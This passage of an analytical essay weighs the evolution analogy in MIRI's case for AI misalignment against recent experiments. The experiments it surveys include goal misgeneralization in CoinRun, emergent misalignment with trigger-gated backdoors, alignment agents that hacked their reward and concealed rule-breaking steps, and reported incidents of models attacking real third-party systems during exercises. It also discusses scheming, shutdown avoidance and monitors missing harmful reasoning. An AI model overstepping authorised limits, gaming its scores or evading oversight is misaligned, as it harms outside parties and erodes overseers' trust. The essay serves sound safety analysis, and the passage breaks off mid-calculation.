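On the first prediction, the evidence up to late 2026 favours a steep rise in AI abilities that may be starting to speed itself up. This is less abrupt than what Soares described, but fast enough that Mowshowitz's comparison with farming and industry seems fair. Evolution adds little to the forecast, which depends on how strongly AI research relies on AI labour and on computing power, because human evolution had no counterpart to either.

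Gradual progress also gives developers warnings that a sudden jump would not, but Yudkowsky doubts that they will get all the warnings they need. He expects that one problem will be an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing else and guess that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, then around half of them will first appear when the AI can already hide them. The halfway point is an illustration, and he has no data for it. The argument applies however fast AI improves, so gradual progress makes the second prediction easier to test but does not make it false.

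### Agents that keep what they learn

Most language models' weights stay fixed between releases. If someone explains a new idea to a chatbot, it may therefore use the idea well for the rest of that conversation but will start the next one without it. A person would normally still remember the idea the next day.

Pope attributes the human leap in ability to culture, which preserved the kind of learning that in other animals died with the individual. He argued that AI developers waste nothing comparable, and for the computation that goes into training he is probably right. But companies also run their models in vast numbers of conversations and long tasks, and whatever a model works out there is mostly lost unless somebody saves it for later training. An agent that kept what it learned and shared it with its copies would remove that loss, somewhat as culture did for humans. The size of the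 resulting jump depends on how much agents discover in use that developers cannot already teach them more easily, and it may be small. Still, Pope's own explanation of the human leap gives some reason to expect another from such agents.

Learning after release would matter even more for alignment. Byrnes points out that a language model improves from one release to the next because people supply more layers, data or training methods, while humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains and no outside help. Testing a system before release can show how it answers a question, but reveals much less about what it will want after years of new ideas, just as knowing someone well at 20 doesn't settle what they will care about at 50. During those years experience would keep correcting the agent's factual mistakes, but only its developers would be correcting its goals.

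Developers could still limit how long an agent runs before somebody reviews what it has learned, keep old copies of its weights to go back to, or require it to ask about anything unfamiliar, which would put Millidge's cautious rule into practice. Byrnes thinks supervising the system like this while it runs would make more difference than any amount of testing beforehand. But such supervision takes money and time, and more of both as the agent becomes more useful. He notes that nobody can employ an AI as a chief executive unless it can keep working out new things in fields its makers could not predict.

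## What trained AI systems show directly

When Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* in 2022, there were few examples of trained systems pursuing the wrong goal beyond agents in simple video games. Since then, researchers have made a language model malicious by training it on one narrow task, others have assigned AI agents to repair such faults, and several of Anthropic's models have broken into real computer systems during tests. All this evidence comes from systems trained by gradient descent, so people can use it without first settling how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection. Most of it concerns only two of the five claims, though, the mismatch and proxy claims, and hardly any concerns the loss claim.

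### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

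Hubinger and colleagues had described almost this experiment in 2019, with red doors instead of coins. The reward was specified correctly, since only the coin earned any, so the failure was one of inner alignment. The mismatch claim is therefore true of gradient descent and no longer depends on the human example. The agent's skills also carried over to new levels while its goal did not, a small example of the contrast Soares drew between abilities and alignment.

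In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin was placed at random, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent went past coins that were not in its way, and its small advantage may come only from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Counting coins therefore made the agent look better aligned than it was. Cannell's count of eight billion humans has a similar weakness.

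The failure was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the levels for each, and the failure became rarer as that share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Developers could fix the problem without reproducing every situation the agent might meet, but they had to notice that the coin's position was predictable and needed to be varied.

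In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is an ordinary correlate of "get the coin", and anyone who looked at a few training levels could have listed it in advance. The experiment supports the proxy claim that a system may pursue a correlate, but not the further claim that the correlate will be strange and hard to predict.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Unlike a game-playing agent, a language model already has concepts such as kindness and honesty when its developers begin to reward it. These concepts should help, but they also make it possible for the model to learn the wrong thing from its training examples and apply it far outside them.

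Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had ordinary safety training, on 6,000 programming exchanges. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model selected open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for, and about 20% of its answers were malicious. Some said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the same questions.

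Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each exchange had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. So the security holes alone did not cause the change. This suggests that the model had learned what kind of assistant would put a hole in somebody's program without telling them, and then behaved like that kind of assistant elsewhere. In another version, the training examples had security holes only when the request contained a certain trigger. That model was also malicious on other subjects, but only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong with it.

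Betley's result surprised the field, including the people who found it. This helps MIRI's case, because its proxy claim is about what engineers can foresee, and here a modest amount of training on one subject changed a model's behaviour on subjects the engineers had not touched. However, the model took on a recognisable human character, the villain, whereas Doomimir joked that chatbots will come to care about things whose names have no translation into human language. If a bad character can spread from a narrow set of examples, a good one might too, although Betley's experiment doesn't test that.

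Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what governs the spread of misalignment beyond narrow training, which they describe as broad but uneven across questions. They first tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a run that fitted the training examples at least as well but left the model better behaved in general. They found no strong example. Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that the order in which a search comes across solutions decides which one it ends up with. In this study, several schedules produced much the same result, and the starting model and the data apparently mattered more than the order. This evidence is only suggestive, because the schedules were compared on a single task.

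Their next finding fits the proxy claim less well. Before the narrow training, they recorded a model's internal activity while it read the test questions, and from those recordings they could predict in some detail how well aligned its answers would be after the training. They also found that the narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on the test questions. The side effects of training can therefore be partly predicted by examining the model beforehand, which the two aliens watching apes on the savannah had no comparable way to do.

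Developers have since turned Betley's security-class control into a technique called inoculation prompting. If some training examples reward a behaviour that the developers don't want to encourage, they add an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The model can then score well by following the instruction, so training is less likely to make it misbehave unasked. When the instruction is removed, the behaviour should mostly disappear. The technique takes little effort, but developers have to know which behaviour to name, so it only helps with faults that somebody has already seen or guessed.

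### Repairs that held

Bensinger expects patches for misalignment to be easy to find and look convincing, but then to fail under pressure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) partly tests this, with AI agents doing the patching. It covers ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception (stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). The agents worked on small models with downloadable weights, each with about two to seven billion weights.

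Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score that all five could see. The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

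If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% after, for example, the method has closed (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gaps has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not win by doing very well on two tests and ignoring the third. Chen and colleagues also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

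For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods also still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and beat the untrained model in almost all of a set of audits that used adversarial conversations. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which there were human ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a race, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck.

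These patches did not fail as soon as they came under pressure, which is evidence against Bensinger's expectation at this scale. In one of the side experiments, agents that optimised against a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over to new tests. Methods carried over better when the tests were varied, just as agents in CoinRun generalised better when the coin's position was varied.

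But people had already described and learned to measure every fault on the list, so the results don't cover faults that have no benchmark yet. The repairs reduced the faults without removing them. A few of the agents making the repairs also hacked their own reward, although the project's aims included getting rid of reward hacking. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded 2.4% of them, about 38, for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise in the scoring would favour it, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules.

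Chen and colleagues caught these cases because they knew roughly what to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the danger that AIs doing alignment research will produce a convincing case for a new model's safety that contains errors neither they nor the humans notice. It sets aside the danger that these AIs are disloyal, and the danger that they find no solution, since people would then at least know they had failed. Much of alignment research consists of vague questions that people judge poorly, so mistakes can accumulate in one direction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related worry about existing tests. Companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

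### When the exercise was real

For most of the debate, the only examples of the divergence claim, that new options can make unchanged goals diverge from the training target, came from human history. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that match the claim more closely than anything else observed in AI so far.

All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to retrieve secret data from a simulated target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other third parties' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481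 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. It now attributes them to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin faults the company for telling Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents came from misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

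The dispute matters here because if Mythos 5 sincerely took the internet for a simulation, it had the right goal and the wrong facts, and its behaviour would be little evidence about the divergence claim. Anthropic tested this by changing the evidence the model saw at points in the transcript and rerunning it from there. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the rest of the context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than its stated reasoning indicated. An honest mistake therefore seems unlikely to be the full explanation, though Anthropic cannot rule out that it was part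 of one.

The incidents are much like the human story. In a sealed exercise, getting the data and getting it without hurting anybody call for the same actions, since nobody is there to hurt. Once the internet was open, the two goals called for different actions, and the models went on getting the data. But the models had not acquired a strange desire of their own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The testers had asked for an attack and switched off the usual safeguards, and the models failed to limit the attack. People can understand that failure and train against it.

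Another important difference from humans is that knowledge changed what some of these models did, whereas biologists use contraception despite knowing what selection favoured. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, and Mythos 5 stopped once it could no longer doubt that the targets were real. The research model also broke off when it realised where it was, though it carried on in most reruns of its transcript. Still, a system that stops when the facts are plain has some concern for what its makers wanted, however easily the task overrode it, while humans have no such concern for genetic fitness.

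Anthropic's search for the cause gives MIRI more evidence. The company went through its training data and models back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. It saw biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to be rewarding it directly. That fits Bensinger's view that the link between training and its results is complicated. Testing before release had not revealed the problem either, as nobody had given a model an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits. One monitoring method, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

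In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took comparable actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks new training tasks aimed at alignment partly explain the improvement, and it found that adding more of them reduces biased reasoning on a test the model had not seen. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were correct.

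In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately connected models to the internet. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, while all the other models together did so in one of 79. This difference suggests that the behaviour depends a good deal on how a particular model was made, rather than being a fixed result of the training method.

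According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether later models behaved better because of better training or because they had become better at recognizing tests. If test recognition explains the improvement, it would disappear outside tests, where it matters. Human evolution can't help decide between the two explanations, because our ancestors never behaved well in response to being tested.

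### Low risk and limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the chance of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because the models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret. It also argues that hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, given the company's experience with earlier models and its test results.

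Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic is right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

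This is the most important piece of evidence for the debate about evolution, because the reassurance depends partly on the models' limited abilities. A model that is safe because training gave it decent goals might stay safe as it becomes more capable, but one that is safe because it could not do much damage becomes less safe with each gain in ability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a year earlier, also partly because of their limited abilities. The models became far more able between the two reviews, and METR still could not base its second judgement mainly on their goals.

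The reviews don't show that the goals are bad, however. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on inner alignment and now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He added that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would want after full reflection and what the median human would, it would be a close call, but he would probably pick the model. This is one researcher's impression, unsupported by any experiment. But it contradicts the starting point of the loss claim, at least for present systems, since nobody would pick the model if its goals were as far from human good as human goals are from genetic fitness. Hubinger is still very worried about future models.

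Someone who accepts his judgement of today's models and shares his worry about later ones needs a reason to think that good behaviour will not last, and present experiments provide very little. In their largest step, Chen and colleagues transferred a repair to a model 4.7 times the size of the original, which is still a small model. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours and involved one model working alone. No one has observed a system much more able than people, or one that could keep control of something important if it chose to. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that abilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", so a developer concedes that something close to the jump claim is possible, without using the evolution analogy. Mythos 5 gives this concession some support, since it was an outlier for the worse and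 Anthropic's checks before its release missed this.

People still turn to human evolution, though it is a single case, for evidence about what happens to a mind's aims as its options grow. Humans are the only species known to have started with few options and ended with enormously more. For the effects of growing abilities, direct evidence should gradually replace the analogy, because each new generation of models tests whether the last one's good behaviour and the last set of repairs carry over. The effects of having more options are harder to test, since nobody can safely give a system real power just to see what it does with it.

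## Which conclusions stand without the evolution analogy

Most of MIRI's reasons for pessimism do not depend on the evolution analogy. They include the arguments that the first serious failure will be the last and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather power. These explain why an AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. MIRI relies more on the analogy to argue that AI will have the wrong goals.

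### The 36 items of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's list on MIRI's website has 36 numbered items after a short introduction. He uses evolution as evidence in only four of them.

| Items | Subject | What Yudkowsky relies on | Role of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A capable AI gathers resources whatever its goal | Resources help with nearly any goal | None |
| 1–2 | AI can far surpass people | AlphaZero's mastery of Go; the physics of tiny machines | None |
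| 3–9 | One critical try, with rivals close behind | Failure kills everyone; computing power spreads | None |
| 10–14 | Safe training has to carry over to dangerous use | Nobody can train on lethal behaviour | None |
| 15 | Fast gains may break many safeguards at once | The human takeoff | Main evidence |
| 16 | Training on a target does not instil the target | Humans and genetic fitness | Main evidence |
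| 17 | Nobody can instil or check a chosen inner property | The state of the field | None |
| 18–20 | Rewards and human feedback mislead | Raters are fallible and can be fooled | None |
| 21–22 | Abilities carry over further than alignment | The world corrects beliefs but not goals | Illustration, plus one step |
| 23–24 | AI will resist correction; human values are too complex to teach | Staying switched on serves most goals | None |
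| 25–33 | Networks are opaque and their plans uncheckable | The state of the field; limits of human checking | None |
| 34–36 | AIs will cooperate with each other and manipulate their guards | Reasoning about very capable agents | None |

The number of items that use evolution is a poor guide to how much the case depends on it, because the items support different parts of the argument. In items 1 to 9 and 25 to 36, Yudkowsky mostly argues that a powerful AI with bad goals would kill everyone, and that people would fail to notice or contain it. His reasons to expect bad goals are mainly in the items about training, which include all four that use evolution.

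Items 10 to 14 are also about training, and they don't depend on the evolution analogy. Developers can't train a dangerous AI by letting it try to kill them and penalizing the attempt. A million failed attempts at a task like building microscopic machines would also be too expensive. Developers therefore have to train in cheap, safe conditions and rely on the good behaviour lasting in expensive, dangerous ones. In item 14 Yudkowsky adds that an AI first weighs a real chance to overpower its makers when it expects to succeed. These points establish that good behaviour must carry over to new conditions, but not that it will fail to, and developers can partly measure how well it does, at least in settings that are safe to stage.

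Items 18 to 20 come closest to replacing item 16. Yudkowsky supposes that training works perfectly and produces an AI that wants high reward. That AI is deadly, because the surest way for it to get its reward is to take control of whoever hands it out. By item 16, an AI that doesn't want its reward wants something its makers didn't choose. But these two cases leave out an AI that wants what its makers were trying to encourage, such as honesty. Yudkowsky answers in item 19 that nobody knows how to aim an AI at things in the world rather than at its own inputs and rewards. He concedes that humans ended up caring about the world "at least partially". On this point the human example counts against him, since people do care about their children, and natural selection had far cruder tools than developers have.

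Item 20 has better support. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns exactly what raters reward will also learn those mistakes. A chatbot that praises a user's bad idea is a mild example.

In item 23, on correction, Yudkowsky writes that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people switch it off without trying to get itself switched off. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for fetching coffee, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. If it disables the switch, it gets 10. If its makers also award 5 points for being switched off, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 points, so the AI still disables it. If they award 20, the AI does best by getting itself switched off at once. Only an award of exactly 10 leaves it indifferent, and then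 it has no reason to keep the switch working. The problem follows from the arithmetic of the AI's goals, so the argument needs no evidence from biology.

In items 25 to 27, Yudkowsky points out that inspecting a medium-strength AI and discovering that it plans to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a strong one without such a plan. If developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they also partly train it to have thoughts that the detector misses. Item 33, in which he calls an AI's thinking "utterly alien", looks weaker than it did in 2022, because researchers who examine language models often find internal features that people can understand.

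Of the two remaining items, item 21, that the world corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals, doesn't depend on the evolution analogy. Item 22 depends on it for one step, the comparison of a core of alignment to a desire for genetic fitness. That comparison is weak for language models, because they learn the relevant concepts early.

### Soares's verdicts on rival plans

Soares's assessment of other people's research depends on a disputed claim far more than *AGI Ruin* does. In July 2022 he reviewed a series of plans for aligning AI, mostly through imagined conversations with the researchers. The descriptions below are his, and he warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans.

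| Plan and researcher | Soares's main objection | Does it need the jump claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Nothing keeps truthfulness in place after the turn | Yes |
| Train a second network to report what the first one knows (Ryan Greenblatt) | The reporter loses track when the AI's concepts change | Yes |
| Split the work among narrow AI services (Eric Drexler) | The services are too weak, or one of them contains a general intelligence | Mostly no |
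| Find a training recipe that gives both ability and alignment, then publish it (Evan Hubinger) | The two will not stay together | Yes |
| Train carefully while watching for inner misalignment (Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah) | Abilities settle into a stable pattern and alignment does not | Yes |
| Let each training step teach ability and values at once (Vivek Hebbar) | Much of the ability will come from elsewhere | Yes |
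| Find concepts that all minds share (John Wentworth) | Aims at the real problem, but probably rests on a false hypothesis | No |
| Look inside networks (Neel Nanda) | Worth doing, but the tools must still work after the turn | Partly |
| Teach AI to extend its concepts to new cases (Stuart Armstrong) | Asking about unclear cases does not aim an AI that has taken the turn | Yes |
| Get companies and states to cooperate (Andrew Critch) | They won't, and officials can't tell good plans from bad | No |

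Six of the ten objections depend on the jump claim, and in three of them Soares uses the human example. He says truthfulness would fall away "like how humans wandered off and invented birth control". He tells Greenblatt and Hebbar that much of human ability lies in culture and textbooks, not in genes, and that an AI may likewise gain abilities that gradient descent didn't give it.

Hebbar argues that if every training step moves an AI a little towards both competence and good values, enough training should deliver both. Soares replies that competence can also compound by means other than training, without matching growth in good values. This reply works for an agent that keeps learning on its own after release, but it is much weaker for a model whose abilities come almost entirely from training. Pope's explanation of the human leap gives a reason to think that most of today's gains come from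 training.

He describes to Greenblatt a scientist who scans mammal brains throughout evolution. The scientist decodes the visual cortex, follows the animals as far as primates, and then watches one species invent language and topology, which the scanner can't interpret. The speed of such a change matters because researchers can retrain the reporter each time if an AI's concepts change over several generations of models, but not if they change in a week.

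One of his objections to truthfulness doesn't depend on any jump. He argues that an AI that filled the universe with diamond would be easier to build than a truthful one, since diamond is only carbon atoms in a certain lattice, while truthfulness depends on what listeners understand and on which omissions count as honest. He thought nobody knew how to build even the diamond-maker, a claim about the state of the field that researchers can check against the systems they train.

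Soares is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the hard part of alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says it is "flatly false" that he thinks alignment is extraordinarily hard on a technical level. He thinks the problem resembles other sciences that people have mastered. If two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly independent research programmes, he would start to think the odds were good. Yudkowsky had expressed similar pessimism that spring. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls the April Fool's Day post in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

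This complaint about effort doesn't come from the evolution analogy, but Soares judges who is working on the hard part by whether their plan would survive a sharp left turn. A reader who expects capabilities to rise steeply under continued supervision would count several more of the ten plans as work on the hard part, and so would be more optimistic about the field.

### Many goals that fit the same training

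When Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI would want anything other than its training target, they begin without evolution. Their answer, on a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that "there are many ways to perform well in training". If you train an AI to paint your barn red, it might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours, your approving looks, or some mixture of these. All of them get the barn painted. The argument has four steps:

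1. Training scores an AI's behaviour in a limited range of situations.
2. Many different goals lead to high-scoring behaviour in those situations.
3. Few of those goals lead to the intended behaviour everywhere else.
4. So the AI will probably have a goal that its makers did not intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares then use humans as an illustration. They point out that people did not rush to sperm and egg banks when these opened, though they queue around the block for a new video game. They also report an informal online poll, which they advise against taking too seriously, in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children. Just over half of about 1,500 people accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, which is a million divided by 46. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the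 offer is worth about 43,500 children, which makes refusing it even odder as a way to spread one's genes.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Knowing that most suitable goals are bad doesn't help much in predicting which one training will produce, unless you also know how training selects among them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer two further arguments on this point.

One conclusion concerns the order in which a search finds solutions, which Yudkowsky mentioned in a single clause in 2022. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, explains it using squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need a brain that could connect winter, food and mating. An urge to hide nuts requires a far simpler brain, so natural selection found the urge first, even though it works clumsily and squirrels seem to lose more than 70% of the nuts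 they hide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, in the same way, to find whatever mechanism improves the score soonest. They add that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into complications, even one with no parallel in biology.

Their example from AI is flattery. Engineers who could write a goal directly might give a chatbot the aim of improving the user's life, and it would then praise people only when praise helped. Chatbots instead seem to have something like an urge to please, which can harm a user who is losing touch with reality. This is decent but ambiguous evidence that search order matters. Training may have produced the urge because it was easier to find, or because raters scored it higher. In the second case, better ratings would fix the problem, and the order of the search would hardly matter.

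The other argument is that human values are complicated. Yudkowsky writes in item 24 that nobody could teach an AI everything humans want on the first try, because what they want is "too weird and complicated". In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares claims that niceness is not "particularly canonical", meaning that minds in general have no tendency to arrive at it. If training finds simple goals more easily, and human values are not simple, training will usually find something else. Carlsmith would reply that developers needn't teach all of human value to get an AI that obeys instructions.

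### Counting goals or weighing them

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, gives the general form of the barn argument: if you draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, you will get an X, unless you have a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They focus on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The report's central argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" schemers to find.

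Belrose and Pope run the same argument on a case where everybody knows the answer. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to get all 992 examples right and then answer anything at all on the rest is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

and hardly any of these functions can add. By counting, the network should have learned its examples and failed on everything else. In fact it learned to add.

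This happens even though networks can learn useless functions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training pictures and badly on new ones, and the networks' accuracy on the new ones was no better than chance. These failed networks were close to the successful one in the space of possible weights. Ordinary training passed among them and reached a network that was 98.5% accurate on new pictures.

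Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat outcomes as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how you divide up the outcomes. For example, if you treat every angle at which a falling die could come to rest as equally likely, you will wrongly expect it to often end up balanced on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody should assign a probability of more than about 0.1% to scheming arising spontaneously.

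The addition example is a fair objection to step 4 of the barn argument. If having many rival goals were enough to make misalignment likely, machine learning would be useless, because there are also many rival functions. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) discussed these arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of the essay, and thinks the alignment field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas".

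Defenders answer that the sensible version of the argument weighs goals as well as counting them. Steven Byrnes points out that counting and simplicity come to the same thing, since a simple rule leaves more of a network's weights free to vary, and so more settings of the weights produce it. That explains why networks learn to add. It also means that a goal's weight, and not the length of the list, decides the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it. The intended goal takes 10 bits, and there are 500 unintended goals that also fit the training. If the unintended ones take 20 bits each, the odds against the intended goal are

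500 × 2^(−20) / 2^(−10) = 500/1,024 ≈ 0.49

and training finds the intended goal about two thirds of the time. If they take 15 bits each, the odds are 500/32 ≈ 15.6 and it finds the intended goal only 6% of the time. The count of 500 never changed. What changed was how much simpler the intended goal was than its rivals, measured by what the network finds simple, and nobody can read that off a list of goals.

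Byrnes's other reply, which is more troubling for the optimists, is that the comparison with addition fails for an AI clever enough to scheme. A network that adds wrongly scores worse in training, but a scheming AI can pursue *any* goal and still give the right answers, because that is the best way to avoid correction. He agrees that this assumes the ability to deceive over long periods, and that the agents in CoinRun were nowhere near it. It therefore matters a lot whether a system becomes good at deception before or after its goals settle, because a system that already has roughly decent goals when it learns to deceive has no reason to hide them.

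Belrose and Pope go too far in putting the chance of scheming at around one in a thousand. Removing an argument for scheming doesn't show that it is that unlikely. Their positive reasons, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change little as the inputs change, are brief and come from smaller systems. They also argue that an AI which behaves well in all the situations it is likely to encounter is aimed at the right thing "in every sense that matters in practice". Their example is a frog that snaps at small black dots, which in its pond are nearly always flies. In the pond it makes no difference whether the frog is after flies or dots, but it would in a tank of floating beads. MIRI is worried about AIs that end up in situations unlike the ones they were trained in.

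So the many-goals argument shows, without relying on evolution, that good behaviour in training does not settle whether a model is aligned. It does not show that misalignment is the normal result of training. A commenter who found the essay's central point important put the objection to MIRI well, arguing that "you don't get what you want out of training" proves too much if it also rules out speech synthesis, or chatbots that follow instructions in languages their instruction training never used.

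### How human-like a safe AI has to be

The loss claim depended least on biology. Soares based it on what happens when similar values are taken to extremes, and he used evolution only to gauge how far an AI's goals might be from human good.

Yudkowsky has since changed his argument slightly. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the book does not argue the old thesis that a small error in values ruins everything, because present technology won't get close enough to the right values for a small error to be the problem. He expects an AI to have aims that look roughly right in training, but to most prefer outcomes that are nowhere near anything people want. The loss claim then depends less on the delicate argument about extremes and more on the claim that training misses by a wide margin, which again relies on the mismatch and proxy claims.

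Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to the loss claim. He accepts that AIs trained by present methods may well have strange motives and, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with unlimited power would produce a result worthless to humans. He objects that nobody needs to build such an AI. Even an AI with *perfect* long-term values would take over, he notes, because taking over would serve those values. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power.

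He thinks that aim tolerates more error, because refusing an action is different from steering the whole future. A person who won't lie refuses to lie now even if that means telling five lies next week, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Recognising which actions to refuse resembles sorting pictures into cats and non-cats, which networks do well although they can be fooled by images that would not fool a person. Making the most cat-like image possible requires a much more accurate concept of a cat, because it magnifies any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. That AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and the difference leads it to grab power.

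Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind with a great many preferences will have at least one that can never be satisfied, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that wanting more is not enough. The AI also weighs how content it is to obey, how much it dislikes particular kinds of wrongdoing, and what it stands to lose if it fails. Some invented numbers show how these interact. An AI values the power it could seize at 10 points and would lose 20 if it tried and failed. At a 70% chance of success, the attempt is worth

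0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

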